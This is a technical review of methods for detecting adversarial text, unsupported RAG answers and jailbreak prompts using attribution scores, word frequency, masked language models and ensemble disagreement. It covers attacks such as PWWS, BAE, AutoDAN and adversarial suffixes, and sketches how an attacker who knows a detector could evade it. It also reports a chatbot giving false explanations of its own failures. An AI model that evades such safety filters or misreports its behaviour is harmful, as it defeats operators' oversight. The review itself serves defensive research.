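The idea came from work on altered pictures, in which tiny changes of colour make a network give the wrong label. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) computed SHAP scores for the neurons in a network's second-to-last layer instead of the pixels, because those neurons respond to high-level features. A picture's SHAP signature consists of every neuron's score for every possible label. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels, the layer had 64 neurons, so each signature had 640 numbers.

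In one example, an attack made the network label a car as a cat. The altered picture's signature had two of the five distinctive rows found in the signatures of normal cars and part of the pattern typical of cats. A small neural network trained on these signatures distinguished altered pictures from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits. The results were about the same (0.965 and 0.973) when Fidel and colleagues left one type of attack out of the training data and tested the detector on that type.

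*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses leave-one-out scores instead. It masks each pixel in turn, records how far the probability of the predicted label falls, and measures the spread of these scores by their interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Most altered pictures had a wider range than normal ones. The measure did poorly on attacks that made the network very confident in the wrong label, so ML-LOO also computes the range for neurons in the middle layers and combines the results.

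ML-LOO's AUROC was high in almost every test, but its recall at a low false-alarm rate varied widely. On one network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.958 against a strong attack. It caught 88% of the altered photographs at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but only 7% at a rate of 1%.

The interquartile range would not work well for text, because a text detector has to use the extreme scores. An attack on a picture can change many pixels slightly, whereas a word-level attack replaces a few words. The interquartile range ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, so two replaced words in a 200-word review would hardly affect it.

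### Training a detector for text

The procedure is much the same whichever attribution method supplies the scores:

1. Collect normal texts like those the classifier will receive. Run one or more attacks on them and keep the altered versions that change the label.
2. Compute attribution scores for the normal and altered texts in the same way.
3. Train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart from the scores alone.
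4. Set the alarm threshold on normal texts that played no part in training, so that the false-alarm rate is acceptable. Then measure recall on altered texts that also played no part.

Each original text and its altered version should go into the same data split. Otherwise, the detector may have trained on a near-copy of a text in the test set.

Huber and colleagues followed this approach with a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions. They cut or padded each text to 100 words, altered it with PWWS and computed DeepSHAP scores for every word and every label. For a film review with two possible labels, the detector's input was therefore 200 numbers. They trained three kinds of detector on four collections, each half normal and half altered:

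| Collection | Examples | F1, neural network | F1, random forest | F1, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (long film reviews) | 3,580 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 940 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| AG News (news items on four topics) | 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| SST-2 (short film comments) | 3,162 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The best scores of 0.96 on IMDb, 0.91 on AG News and 0.77 on SST-2 come from more than one detector, so an operator who has to choose one in advance should expect slightly lower scores. A linear support vector machine reached only 0.67 on AG News, which suggests that the useful signal lies in combinations of attribution scores that a simple weighted sum misses. The F1 score levelled off at about 3,000 to 4,000 examples.

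When Huber and colleagues plotted the attribution scores for the AG News articles in two dimensions, the normal articles formed four clusters, one for each topic. Most of the altered articles fell into a single separate cluster, whatever their original topic.

The detectors did much worse on collections they had not trained on. One trained on IMDb had an F1 score of 0.56 on SST-2, and one trained on SST-2 had 0.42 on IMDb. Random guessing gives 0.50 when half the texts are altered. Training on Yelp worked better, with 0.71 on IMDb and 0.66 on SST-2. One possible reason for the poor transfer is that the attribution scores stay in word order, so a detector can learn where in a text the attack tends to make changes, and this may differ between collections.

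### Word-level differential reaction

Mosca and colleagues, from the same research group, avoided this problem by sorting the scores. They also replaced SHAP with a simpler measure, the word-level differential reaction (WDR). For word xᵢ of text x, it is

WDR(xᵢ) = f(x without xᵢ)_y* − max f(x without xᵢ)_y,

where y* is the label the classifier gives the full text, f(…)_y is the logit for label y, and the maximum runs over all labels other than y*. The program replaces xᵢ with a marker for an unknown word. A positive WDR means the label stays the same without the word, and a negative one means it changes.

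In the altered film review from the start of this report, the classifier's label is positive. Masking "tough" gives a logit of −1.50 for positive and 2.14 for negative, so the WDR is −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64. In the original review the label is negative. Masking "worst" gives 1.68 for negative and −1.75 for positive, so the WDR is 1.68 + 1.75 = 3.43. The other published scores follow the same pattern:

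| Word masked | WDR, original review | WDR, altered review |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Only the two words the attacker changed have negative scores, but every score in the altered review is lower than its counterpart in the original, even for unchanged words. WDR measures the predicted label's lead after a word is removed, and the altered review had a smaller lead to begin with. A detector trained on these scores may therefore respond partly to closeness to the decision boundary, and some normal reviews are also close to it.

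The detector's input is the sorted list of WDR scores, padded with zeros to a fixed length. Mosca and colleagues tried six types of classifier on this input and got F1 scores from 90.4% to 92.4%. They chose XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees. They then used SHAP to explain the detector and found that the first three scores had the most influence, which fits their observation that replacing two or three words is enough to change the label of most texts.

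### Replacing rare words

Word frequency, like attribution, can help find altered words. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, noticed that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In PWWS attacks on a classifier of IMDb reviews, the words removed were typically about twelve times as frequent in the training data as their replacements.

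FGWS replaces each word below a chosen frequency with its most common synonym or near-synonym and runs the classifier again. It flags the text as altered if the probability of the predicted label falls by more than a threshold. In one example, a classifier labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% probability. The PWWS attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the classifier then gave negative a probability of 56.3%. FGWS changed both words back, and the probability of negative fell to 0.1%.

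FGWS needs only two runs of the classifier per text, and an analyst can easily see which words it replaced. On IMDb reviews, with RoBERTa as the classifier, it caught 76.4% of PWWS attacks at a false-alarm rate of 9.3%. On SST-2, it caught 65.6% at a false-alarm rate of 11.4%. But it can detect an attacker's replacement words only if they are rarer than the words FGWS would substitute for them.

### Transfer to other models, texts and attacks

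Mosca and colleagues trained their detector on IMDb reviews that PWWS had altered to fool DistilBERT. They tested it in other settings without retraining, and compared it with FGWS, whose frequency threshold they had tuned on the training setting. The other attacks included TextFooler, which replaces important words with words that have similar vectors, and BAE, which uses the language model BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context.

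| Classifier, texts and attack | WDR, F1 | WDR, recall | FGWS, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, IMDb, PWWS (training setting) | 92.1% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| BERT, IMDb, PWWS | 92.4% | 92.5% | 89.8% |
| LSTM, IMDb, PWWS | 84.1% | 86.8% | 80.0% |
| Convolutional network, IMDb, PWWS | 84.3% | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| DistilBERT, AG News, PWWS | 93.1% | 96.1% | 89.5% |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 74.1% | 85.1% | 78.9% |
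| DistilBERT, IMDb, TextFooler | 94.2% | 97.3% | 86.0% |
| DistilBERT, IMDb, BAE | 88.0% | 96.3% | 65.6% |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | 68.5% | 82.2% | 29.4% |

WDR transfers much better than the SHAP detector of Huber and colleagues. It works on AG News, which has four labels instead of two, because the formula compares the predicted label only with the highest-scoring other label. The two papers used different classifiers as well as different scores, so their results don't show that sorting caused the improvement. A later experiment with similar scores suggests that sorting helps. On IMDb reviews attacked with PWWS, it raised one detector's F1 score from 0.866 to 0.946.

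The results with BAE show the limits of relying on word frequency, as FGWS does. BAE chooses replacements that suit their context, and FGWS caught only 50.2% of them on IMDb and 18.5% on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short reviews. WDR still caught most of them, because the label depends on the replaced words whether or not they are rare. But it also raised many false alarms on the short reviews, so its F1 score there was low.

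### Filling in masked words

The experiment with sorted scores comes from *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a detector called MLMD. The detector masks each word in turn, uses RoBERTa to fill the gap with three likely words, and runs the classifier on each completed text. Its score is the share of those texts that keep the original label. This share is close to 1 for normal texts, and a low share suggests an attack.

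Suppose an attacker replaces two words in a 20-word comment. MLMD produces 60 completed texts, three for each word, so six of them fill in a word the attacker replaced. If only those six change the label, the score is 54/60, or 0.90. In a 200-word review, two replacements would give 594/600, or 0.99, which is hard to tell from the score of a normal text. MLMD still did well on long reviews, so either the attacks replaced more words in them, or filling in other words also changed the label because the text was close to the decision boundary.

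Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on sets of 500 normal and 500 altered texts. With BERT as the classifier, the F1 scores included these:

| Texts | Average length | Attack | FGWS | WDR | MLMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 215 words | PWWS | 0.881 | 0.950 | 0.945 |
| IMDb | 215 words | TextFooler | 0.867 | 0.949 | 0.947 |
| AG News | 43 words | PWWS | 0.885 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| AG News | 43 words | TextFooler | 0.868 | 0.971 | 0.985 |
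| SST-2 | 20 words | PWWS | 0.790 | 0.800 | 0.848 |
| SST-2 | 20 words | TextFooler | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.903 |
| SST-2 | 20 words | DeepWordBug | – | 0.737 | 0.839 |

On long reviews, WDR and MLMD are nearly equal here, though MLMD had a clear lead on IMDb with some other classifiers. MLMD's advantage on short comments is larger and more consistent. DeepWordBug alters letters instead of whole words. FGWS has no score against it because a synonym dictionary does not contain misspellings.

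Most of MLMD's signal comes from masking. On AG News, leaving the masks in place instead of filling them lowered accuracy and F1 scores by an average of one to five points. Filling them takes extra computation. MLMD runs the classifier 645 times on a 215-word review, compared with about 215 times for WDR and twice for FGWS. An operator could screen all texts with FGWS and run a slower method on the ones it flags, but this would miss attacks like BAE that FGWS seldom catches.

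### Why short texts are harder

In a short text, a single word may decide the label even if nobody has altered the text. If a comment reads "a thoughtful comedy", masking "thoughtful" leaves no opinion, and the classifier may switch to negative. "Thoughtful" would then have a negative WDR, as an attacker's replacement word would. A 215-word review normally contains many other words that support the same label.

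The results on Rotten Tomatoes fit this explanation. Mosca and colleagues report F1 scores averaged over the altered and the normal texts. With BAE on the short reviews, the average F1 of 68.5% and the recall of 82.2% imply that the detector flagged roughly 44% of the normal reviews. The same calculation gives about 10% in the training setting. The detector still caught most attacks on short reviews, but it wrongly flagged many more normal reviews than it did in the training setting.

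FGWS has a different problem with short texts. It replaces only rare words, and a 20-word comment may contain very few of them, so a single substitution can decide the result. This may be why its F1 score on SST-2 fell from 0.790 against PWWS to 0.711 against TextFooler. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database that FGWS also uses, which makes PWWS's changes easier for FGWS to reverse.

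### Why balanced test sets flatter the detectors

Half of the test texts in these experiments were altered, so the F1 scores don't show how few alarms would be correct if attacks were rare. MLMD's threshold adds to this problem because Zhang and colleagues chose it to maximise accuracy, which gives false alarms and missed attacks equal weight on a balanced set. With one attack per thousand texts, the threshold that maximises accuracy would be far stricter and would miss more attacks.

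The normal examples may also be easier to classify than real inputs. Yang and colleagues, for instance, used only pictures that the network had classified correctly. Real inputs include sarcastic, mixed and badly written reviews that a classifier gets wrong or barely gets right. These are close to the decision boundary, so masking a word can change their label too. How much the resulting alarms matter depends on their use. An operator who has a person check doubtful outputs may welcome an alarm about a borderline review, but one who uses alarms to suspend attackers' accounts would punish innocent users.

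A better test would use a random sample of real inputs for the normal group, including those the classifier gets wrong, and report recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% takes at least several thousand normal texts. The comparison of the three methods used only 500, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.2%.

### Larger classifiers

Even the largest text classifiers in these experiments, such as BERT and RoBERTa, are small by current standards, so the F1 scores above are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on a large language model prompted to classify text.

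The methods could also be used with large language models. WDR needs a logit or log-probability for each label, which some providers withhold. MLMD's basic score needs only the labels, so it also works with a model that returns only text. Zhang and colleagues found that adding the classifier's confidence scores improved the results only slightly. The number of runs is a bigger obstacle, since few operators would pay for 645 calls to a large model to check one film review.

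Newer detectors try to be more selective about which words they examine. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) ranks words by gradients, attention and other measures of importance. It includes randomly chosen words as a control, to separate the benefit of good attribution scores from the effect of masking any words at all. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) combines gradients with a masked language model like the one in MLMD. *RTD-Guard* (2026) uses replaced-token detection, in which a model predicts which words were swapped.

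Another approach, used in *ExplainableGuard* (2025), is to prompt a large language model to reason step by step, identify the altered words and repair the text. In one case, the model's output described "gurl" as a deliberate misspelling of "girl", probably meant to get past a child-safety filter. People rated the explanations as clearer and more useful than those from a simplified version of the method. But a clear explanation can still be wrong about which word fooled a classifier, and testing it requires removing that word and running the classifier again.

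### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows that a detector looks for words whose removal changes the label can alter the text so that no single word has this effect. In the altered film review, masking "tough" lowered the positive label's lead from 4.02 to −3.64, a drop of 7.66. If the effects of words added up, further replacements that raised the lead above 7.66 would keep the label positive even with "tough" masked. All the WDR scores would then be positive, as in a normal review. Leave-one-out has the same weakness when either of two passages is enough to produce an answer.

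Some ordinary attacks already push text well past the decision boundary. *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning* (Devabhakthini, Parida and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a comment praising a film that "offers that rare combination of entertainment and education". Changing "offers" to "prescribes" and "rare" to "sparse" moved the classifier's prediction from 100% positive to 100% negative.

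Experiments on images suggest that detection may get much worse when attacks vary in how confident they make the network. Against the standard version of one strong attack on CIFAR-10, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 86% of altered images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When Yang and colleagues varied the network's confidence and trained the detector on the resulting images, the AUROC fell to 0.840 and recall to 25%. These attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

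Fidel et al., Mosca et al., and Zhang et al. all raise the possibility of attacks designed to evade their detectors, but none of them tests one. Fidel et al. note that such an attack would be difficult because SHAP scores are not differentiable, so the attacker cannot follow a gradient to lower them. This offers less protection for text, because PWWS and similar attacks try out replacements and compare the outputs, and an attacker with a copy of the detector could compare its scores in the same way. The attack would be possible but slow, since each candidate text would need a full set of WDR scores.

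Zhang and colleagues argue that evading MLMD would be hard because the attacker would need replacements that are normal under a masked language model. The BAE attack already uses such a model to choose its replacements, but they did not test MLMD against it.

Mozes and colleagues came closest to testing an evasive attack on text. In preliminary experiments, they restricted attacks to replacements as common as the original words, which would hide the attacks from FGWS. The attacks became much less successful because fewer words were available. Evading WDR takes additional replacements, each of which should make the text more likely to look odd to a human reader.

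## Detecting unsupported answers and jailbreak prompts from attribution patterns

When a language model summarises a document, the names and figures in the summary should come from the document. If attribution scores show that the document contributed almost nothing to a figure, the model may have made it up. Jailbreak prompts can also produce an unusual attribution pattern, in which the wording around a harmful request influences the output more than the instructions the model should follow. Detectors built on this idea compare how much each part of the input influences the output, rather than looking for one altered word.

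Most work on unsupported answers concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for relevant documents and the model answers from the results.

### Scoring an answer with and without its documents

The simplest test treats all the documents as one part and computes its leave-one-out score for each sentence of the answer. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, runs a language model over the finished answer twice, once with the documents and once without. For a sentence of m tokens,

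gap = (1/m) × Σ [ log p(token with the documents) − log p(token without them) ],

where both probabilities also depend on the answer's earlier tokens. Suppose the tokens of a supported sentence have an average log-probability of −0.6 with the documents and −2.4 without them. The gap is 1.8. For an invented sentence the averages might be −1.9 and −2.0, a gap of only 0.1. The detector flags sentences with a small gap.

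Bouke tested this on 600 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the unsupported passages. The AUROC for single sentences was 0.717 to 0.745, depending on which of six open models scored them. None of the six had written the answers, so the method can also score answers from a closed model. Prompting a 14-billion-parameter model to judge each sentence was more accurate, but took about 47 times as much computation as the smallest scorer.

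Like the traceback scores for passages, the gap measures how much an answer depends on the documents, not whether they support it. Bouke's detector was weakest on short factual questions, which the scorer can often answer from memory. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that when a model's memory and the retrieved text agree, the output does not show which one the model used. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models made more errors when they answered from the wrong source, but that using the right source did not guarantee a correct answer.

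Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, also measured how much each part of an answer draws on the answer's earlier parts. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a token's score backwards through the network while keeping the total constant. Unsupported fragments drew more on the model's own earlier text and less on the documents. Their detector gives each fragment and the text it drew on most to a small model that checks whether the two agree. It did better overall than earlier detectors on two collections. But the small model was already trained to check facts, so the attribution scores may explain only part of the improvement.

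### Splitting a token's probability among seven sources

*TPA* (Lu, Lu et al., 2025) divides the influence more finely. A language model represents the current position in the text as a long vector. Each layer adds to this vector the output of the attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which holds much of what the model learned in training. After the last layer, a normalization step rescales the vector, and the model converts it into probabilities.

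TPA reads off the probability of the token the model actually wrote before and after each step, and credits the step with the change. If Φ(h) is the probability read directly from vector h, h₀ is the initial vector and h_L is the vector after the last layer, then

P = Φ(h₀) + Σ (attention change + feed-forward change) + [ P − Φ(h_L) ],

where the sum runs over all layers and the last bracket is the contribution of the final normalization. For a one-layer model writing the token "2019", the readings might be:

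| Step | Probability of "2019" afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Initial embedding | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Final normalization | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The contributions add up to exactly 0.60 because every intermediate reading is added once and subtracted once. The readings would cancel whatever their values, so the exact sum does not show that they are meaningful. The model uses only the last reading. TPA also takes the earlier readings without the normalization that the model applies before its output, so the final term includes any mismatch this causes.

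The approximation comes when TPA divides the attention contribution among the heads, and then among the tokens they attended to. Head h gets the share

exp(Δz_h) / Σ exp(Δz_j),

where Δz_h is the amount the head adds to the token's logit and the sum runs over all heads in the layer. TPA then splits each head's share among four sources in proportion to its attention weights: the user's query, the documents, the earlier tokens of the answer, and the current token. With the initial embedding, the feed-forward layers and the final normalization, that makes seven sources.

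Suppose the layer has two heads, which change the logit of "2019" by 2 and −1. Their shares are 95.3% and 4.7%, so they get 0.286 and 0.014 of the 0.30. The second head made "2019" less likely but still gets a positive score, because exponentials are always positive. If the heads gave 70% and 20% of their attention to the documents, the documents contribute 0.286 × 0.7 + 0.014 × 0.2 = 0.203. Attention weights are also only a rough guide to influence.

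A large feed-forward contribution is normal for a word like "of" but suspicious for a name. Lu and colleagues therefore average each source's contribution separately for each part of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numerals. With seven sources and 18 parts of speech, this gives 126 numbers per answer. They train five small XGBoost classifiers on these numbers and combine the predictions by voting.

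### Results on five language models

The detector did better than the best competing method in most of the RAGTruth tests:

| Model that wrote the answers | TPA, AUROC | Best other, AUROC | TPA, F1 | Best other, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.787 | 0.761 | 0.724 | 0.719 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.798 | 0.773 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.784 | 0.780 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.910 | 0.842 | 0.870 | 0.800 |
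| Qwen3-8B | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.601 | 0.549 |

TPA's lead is largest on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, but there Lu and colleagues compared it with only two other methods. On the Llama models they compared it with more than a dozen, including prompted judges and detectors that use the model's hidden states. Hu and colleagues counted 510 answers with unsupported content among the 989 RAGTruth answers from Llama2-7B. Flagging all 989 would give an F1 score of about 0.68, not far below TPA's 0.724.

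On Dolly, a second dataset of only 100 answers, TPA had the higher F1 score for Llama2-13B (0.808 against 0.760) and Llama3-8B (0.753 against 0.710), but not for Llama2-7B (0.753 against 0.783). Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, labeled the answers from Qwen3-8B. Its labels matched human labels on 82% of a sample of Llama2-7B answers.

Sorting by part of speech seems to help. When Lu and colleagues averaged over all words instead, the F1 score on RAGTruth fell by about two to five points, depending on the model. Leaving out the final normalization lowered the score by 5.8% on Llama3-8B.

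TPA requires full access to the model's internals and took about 20 seconds per answer on one A100 GPU. For closed models, *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) runs the source and the answer through a separate open model and trains a detector on that model's activations. Detection on RAGTruth was better with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the open model than with an 8-billion-parameter one.

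### A signal that reverses between models

A large contribution of the final normalization to numerals was a strong sign of a hallucination in the detector for Llama2-7B, but in the detector for Llama2-13B a larger contribution was evidence that the answer was supported. The documents' contribution to nouns was the most useful signal for some models, while their contribution to prepositions was the most useful for Llama3-8B.

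An operator who applied a rule about numerals from the smaller Llama2 model to the larger one would therefore flag the wrong answers. Each language model needs its own labelled answers and classifier, and an update to the model is a reason to retest the classifier.

Lu and colleagues suggest that larger models may use normalization differently. The difference could also come from the classifiers, since the seven contributions overlap and equally accurate classifiers may rely on different ones. Retraining each classifier on several samples of the same answers would show whether the direction stays the same.

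Lu and colleagues found the reversal by applying SHAP to the small classifiers, not to the language models. Papers in this field often blur the distinction between explaining a detector and explaining a language model. In the "2019" example, TPA's score of 0.15 for the final normalization describes the language model, since it means that the token's probability rose by 0.15 at that step. A SHAP score for the same feature would measure how far it moved the detector's verdict towards "hallucination". A high SHAP score would show that the detector relies on the feature, but not that normalization made the language model produce an unsupported date.

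*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) includes a baseline that uses SHAP to mark the words that lead a classifier to label a prompt unsafe. Those words explain the classifier's label, but a chatbot given the same prompt may comply or refuse because of other words.

### Which parts of a jailbreak prompt matter

In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) put a short, harmless instruction, such as a reminder to be a good assistant, before every prompt and used gradients to measure how much the instruction contributed to the first token of the answer. On Vicuna-7B, an older open chatbot, the instruction contributed more when the prompt was harmless than when it was a jailbreak. The difference was smaller when measured over the first five or ten tokens.

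Prompt length may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues corrected for length by multiplying the instruction's share of the total score by √((m + q)/m), where m is the number of tokens in the instruction and q is the number in the prompt. If every token had equal influence, the corrected score would be √(m/(m + q)). For a six-token instruction, that is 0.50 before an 18-token prompt and 0.10 before a 594-token one. A long prompt would therefore lower the instruction's score even if none of the prompt's words had unusual influence.

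Their detector adds the instruction and measures the model's confidence in its first token, without computing attribution scores. The theory is that jailbreaks lower this confidence. The check adds almost nothing to the running time. Against AutoDAN, a program that writes readable jailbreak prompts, the AUROC was 0.958 on Llama2-7B and 0.796 on Vicuna-7B. Without the instruction, it was 0.887 on Llama2-7B but only 0.171 on Vicuna-7B, far below chance, because Vicuna-7B was more confident on jailbreaks than on harmless prompts. So the direction of this signal also depends on the model. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector lowered the AUROC on Vicuna-7B to 0.476.

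*Localize and Neutralize* (2026), which deals with models that read images, points out that attributing the first output token to parts of the input reveals little if the attacker's intended answer begins with a token the model would have written anyway.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, instead explained an internal refusal signal, a direction in the model's vectors that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured how much each attention head adds to the signal and divided that amount among the words of the prompt, treating the harmful request and the surrounding attack wording separately. The request affected all the heads they compared similarly. The attack wording lowered the activity of one group of heads, mostly in the early layers, by a median of about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the activity of another group, mostly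 in the middle layers, by about the same amount.

Yin and colleagues had sorted the heads into these groups by whether attacks lowered or raised their activity, so some gap had to appear. The new finding is that the gap comes from the attack wording rather than the request. The evidence covers two models, with 378 successful attacks on one and 176 on the other.

The attack leaves part of the harm signal in place, so it can still be detected. The proposed detector averages the strongest of many such internal signals and needs no training beyond setting thresholds. Across ten prompt collections, its average F1 score with Llama-3-8B was 0.888, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, the best dedicated safety model tested. With Llama-2-7B, its average was only 0.752.

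Others have explained the verdict of a separate judge. *JailNewsBench* (2026) used integrated gradients to divide a judge's harm score for fake news among the original instruction, the jailbreak instruction and the news article. It concluded that the two instructions play separate roles in the attack's success and the output's quality. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) studied conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges over several messages. It replaced parts of the user's messages with neutral text, replayed the conversations to see which replacements made the chatbot behave safely, and trained a model to recognise the parts that mattered.

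Deleting the text this model ranked highest, up to 15% of the user's words, changed 50.6% of the "unsafe" verdicts of the safety filter Llama Guard to "safe". Deleting random words changed 17.7%, and deleting suspicious-looking vocabulary changed 7.2%. The difference was smaller with a second filter, ShieldGemma, where deleting the highest-ranked text changed 28.7% of the verdicts and deleting random words changed 15.2%. When the chatbot was asked to explain its own failure, its explanations had a false-attribution rate of 99.3%, compared with 28.7% for the trained model.

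### Deleting the top-scored words before a second check

Those flipped verdicts show that the deleted words mattered to the filter, but using the same deletion to screen prompts would be a mistake because it removes the evidence of harm, and the filter then passes what is left. A defence that deletes words before a second check has to remove the words that make the prompt look safe. The operator can find these words by computing attribution scores for the "safe" label and selecting the words that support it.

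In *Explain-Delete-Defend*, Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac (2025) used SHAP to help a small safety filter catch harmful requests followed by a computer-generated string of up to 20 tokens. They ran the filter, used SHAP to find the tokens that most supported "safe", deleted them and ran the filter again. At best, the filter caught about 75% of the attacks with the longest strings, when they deleted 55% of the tokens. When they deleted only 15% to 25%, it caught fewer than 40% of the attacks with strings of eight tokens or more.

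The established alternative, Erase-and-Check, runs the filter on many shortened copies of the prompt and flags the prompt if any copy looks harmful. A faster version that checks a random 30% of the copies caught more than 90% of jailbreak prompts. Djema and colleagues say their method is much faster because it runs the filter only twice, but they don't count the runs SHAP needs to compute its scores. If the defender knows that the adversarial string comes at the end and has at most 20 tokens, Erase-and-Check needs only about 21 runs, and a sampled SHAP explanation can easily need more.

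Deletion worked better when the attributions were computed on the chatbot itself, Vicuna-7B, which then answered the shortened prompt. Deleting the top 5% of tokens reduced harmful answers from 100% to 20%, and deleting the top 20% reduced them to about 5%. Deleting more did not help. But the judge also counted nonsensical and empty answers as harmless, so the chatbot did not necessarily refuse the other requests.

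This is one small study of one type of attack, and one of its main figures cannot be right as stated. Djema and colleagues report that the highest-scoring 5% of tokens included, on average, all 20 tokens of the added string. That would require prompts of at least 400 tokens, but the requests in their test set are typically a single sentence. The reported figure also falls as the top-scoring group is widened, whereas the share of the string found in that group could only rise or stay the same. The figure may instead be the share of top-scoring tokens that belong to the string.

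Subramanian and colleagues offer somewhat stronger evidence for deleting text and answering again. They removed the top-ranked 15% of the user's words from test conversations and had the chatbot regenerate its later replies. Of the final replies that had been unsafe and could be compared, 84.3% became safe. But their scores came from a model trained on the effects of such replacements, so the result provides little evidence about SHAP.

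Both replay experiments started from harmful conversations or requests, and Djema and colleagues measured their filter's detection rate only on harmful prompts. An operator would also need to know how many ordinary prompts the filter flags after half their words are removed, and how much the removal worsens the chatbot's answers. Defences that vote over many randomly shortened copies of a prompt, the kind Wang and Jia set out to explain, at least do not depend on a single ranking of the words.

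## Measuring disagreement between models

A vote over shortened copies of a prompt compares whole outputs, so it needs no scores for individual words. An operator can get outputs to compare in three ways:

- Several models read the same input, and the program compares their outputs.
- One model answers the same input several times, sampling its tokens at random. The more the answers vary, the less certain the model is.
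- One model reads changed copies of the input, for example with different words masked. If the output changes, it depended on the missing words.

Sampling one model repeatedly, comparing it with other models, and masking part of its input detect different faults. A model with a backdoor may give the attacker's answer every time it reads the trigger, so repeated samples agree. A second model without the backdoor would probably answer differently, and so would the first model if the trigger were masked. When a model invents a date in reply to a short question, there is no trigger to mask, but other models may give different dates.

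### Setting up a check

The operator first chooses the members of the ensemble. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, say the members should cover the range of plausible answers, should not be near-copies of each other, and should count for more if they are more reliable. They used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from five developers and weighted them equally because they were about equally accurate. *Ensemble Model Divergence Analysis for Adversarial Prompt Detection in Generative AI Systems* (2026), a design published without test results, also varies the models' age and safety tuning, and may add small "canary" models. The drawback of a weak member is that it often disagrees simply because it is wrong.

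The next step is to measure the distance between outputs. For classifiers, the program can compare labels or probabilities. Written answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, so it is common to turn each answer into a vector and compute the cosine distance. This is fast, but "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" may get similar vectors. Asking a language model whether two answers mean the same thing handles such cases better, but adds noise. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Leaderboards* that a model judging database migrations changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature zero. Judging the same pairs of answers twice shows how much of the disagreement comes from the judge.

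The disagreement threshold should be based on scores from normal traffic. If the operator scores 10,000 ordinary inputs and accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 100 of them exceed. Requests for poems produce more varied answers than requests for sums, so each kind of task may need its own threshold. Updating any of the models is a reason to set the thresholds again.

The operator decides what an alarm triggers. The system could hold the answer for a person to review, pass the question to a stronger model, or just record the event. *Ensemble Model Divergence Analysis* proposes running the check alongside the main model to save time, and counting each user's alarms to support enforcement. However, the alarm may then come after the user has read the answer, and counting alarms could penalise people who ask open-ended questions.

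### Classifiers that disagree about altered inputs

An attacker who alters a text to fool a classifier keeps the changes that move that classifier's output. Those changes may barely affect another classifier with different training data or a different design. Wei and Liu (2020) explain in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* that if the gradients of two image classifiers point in different directions, a change that pushes one towards the wrong label may not push the other. They also warn that an ensemble made up only of models less accurate than the one it protects is a poor defence.

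Early work trained networks to disagree. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five image classifiers together to minimise

J = −(1/N) Σ ln σₙ(correct label, x) + λ × average over pairs of [ σₙ(x̃) · σₘ(x̃) ],

where N is the number of classifiers, x a clean picture, x̃ the same picture with random noise, and σₙ the label probabilities from classifier n. The first term rewards correct labels on clean pictures. The second penalises agreement on noisy ones, and λ sets its weight. With two labels, two classifiers that both give the first label 0.9 have a product of 0.82, while two that favour opposite labels with the same confidence have a product of 0.18.

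Each classifier ranks the labels, starting from 0 for the most likely. The program adds up each label's ranks across the classifiers, and the smallest total is the disagreement. If all five classifiers rank "cat" first, the disagreement is 0.

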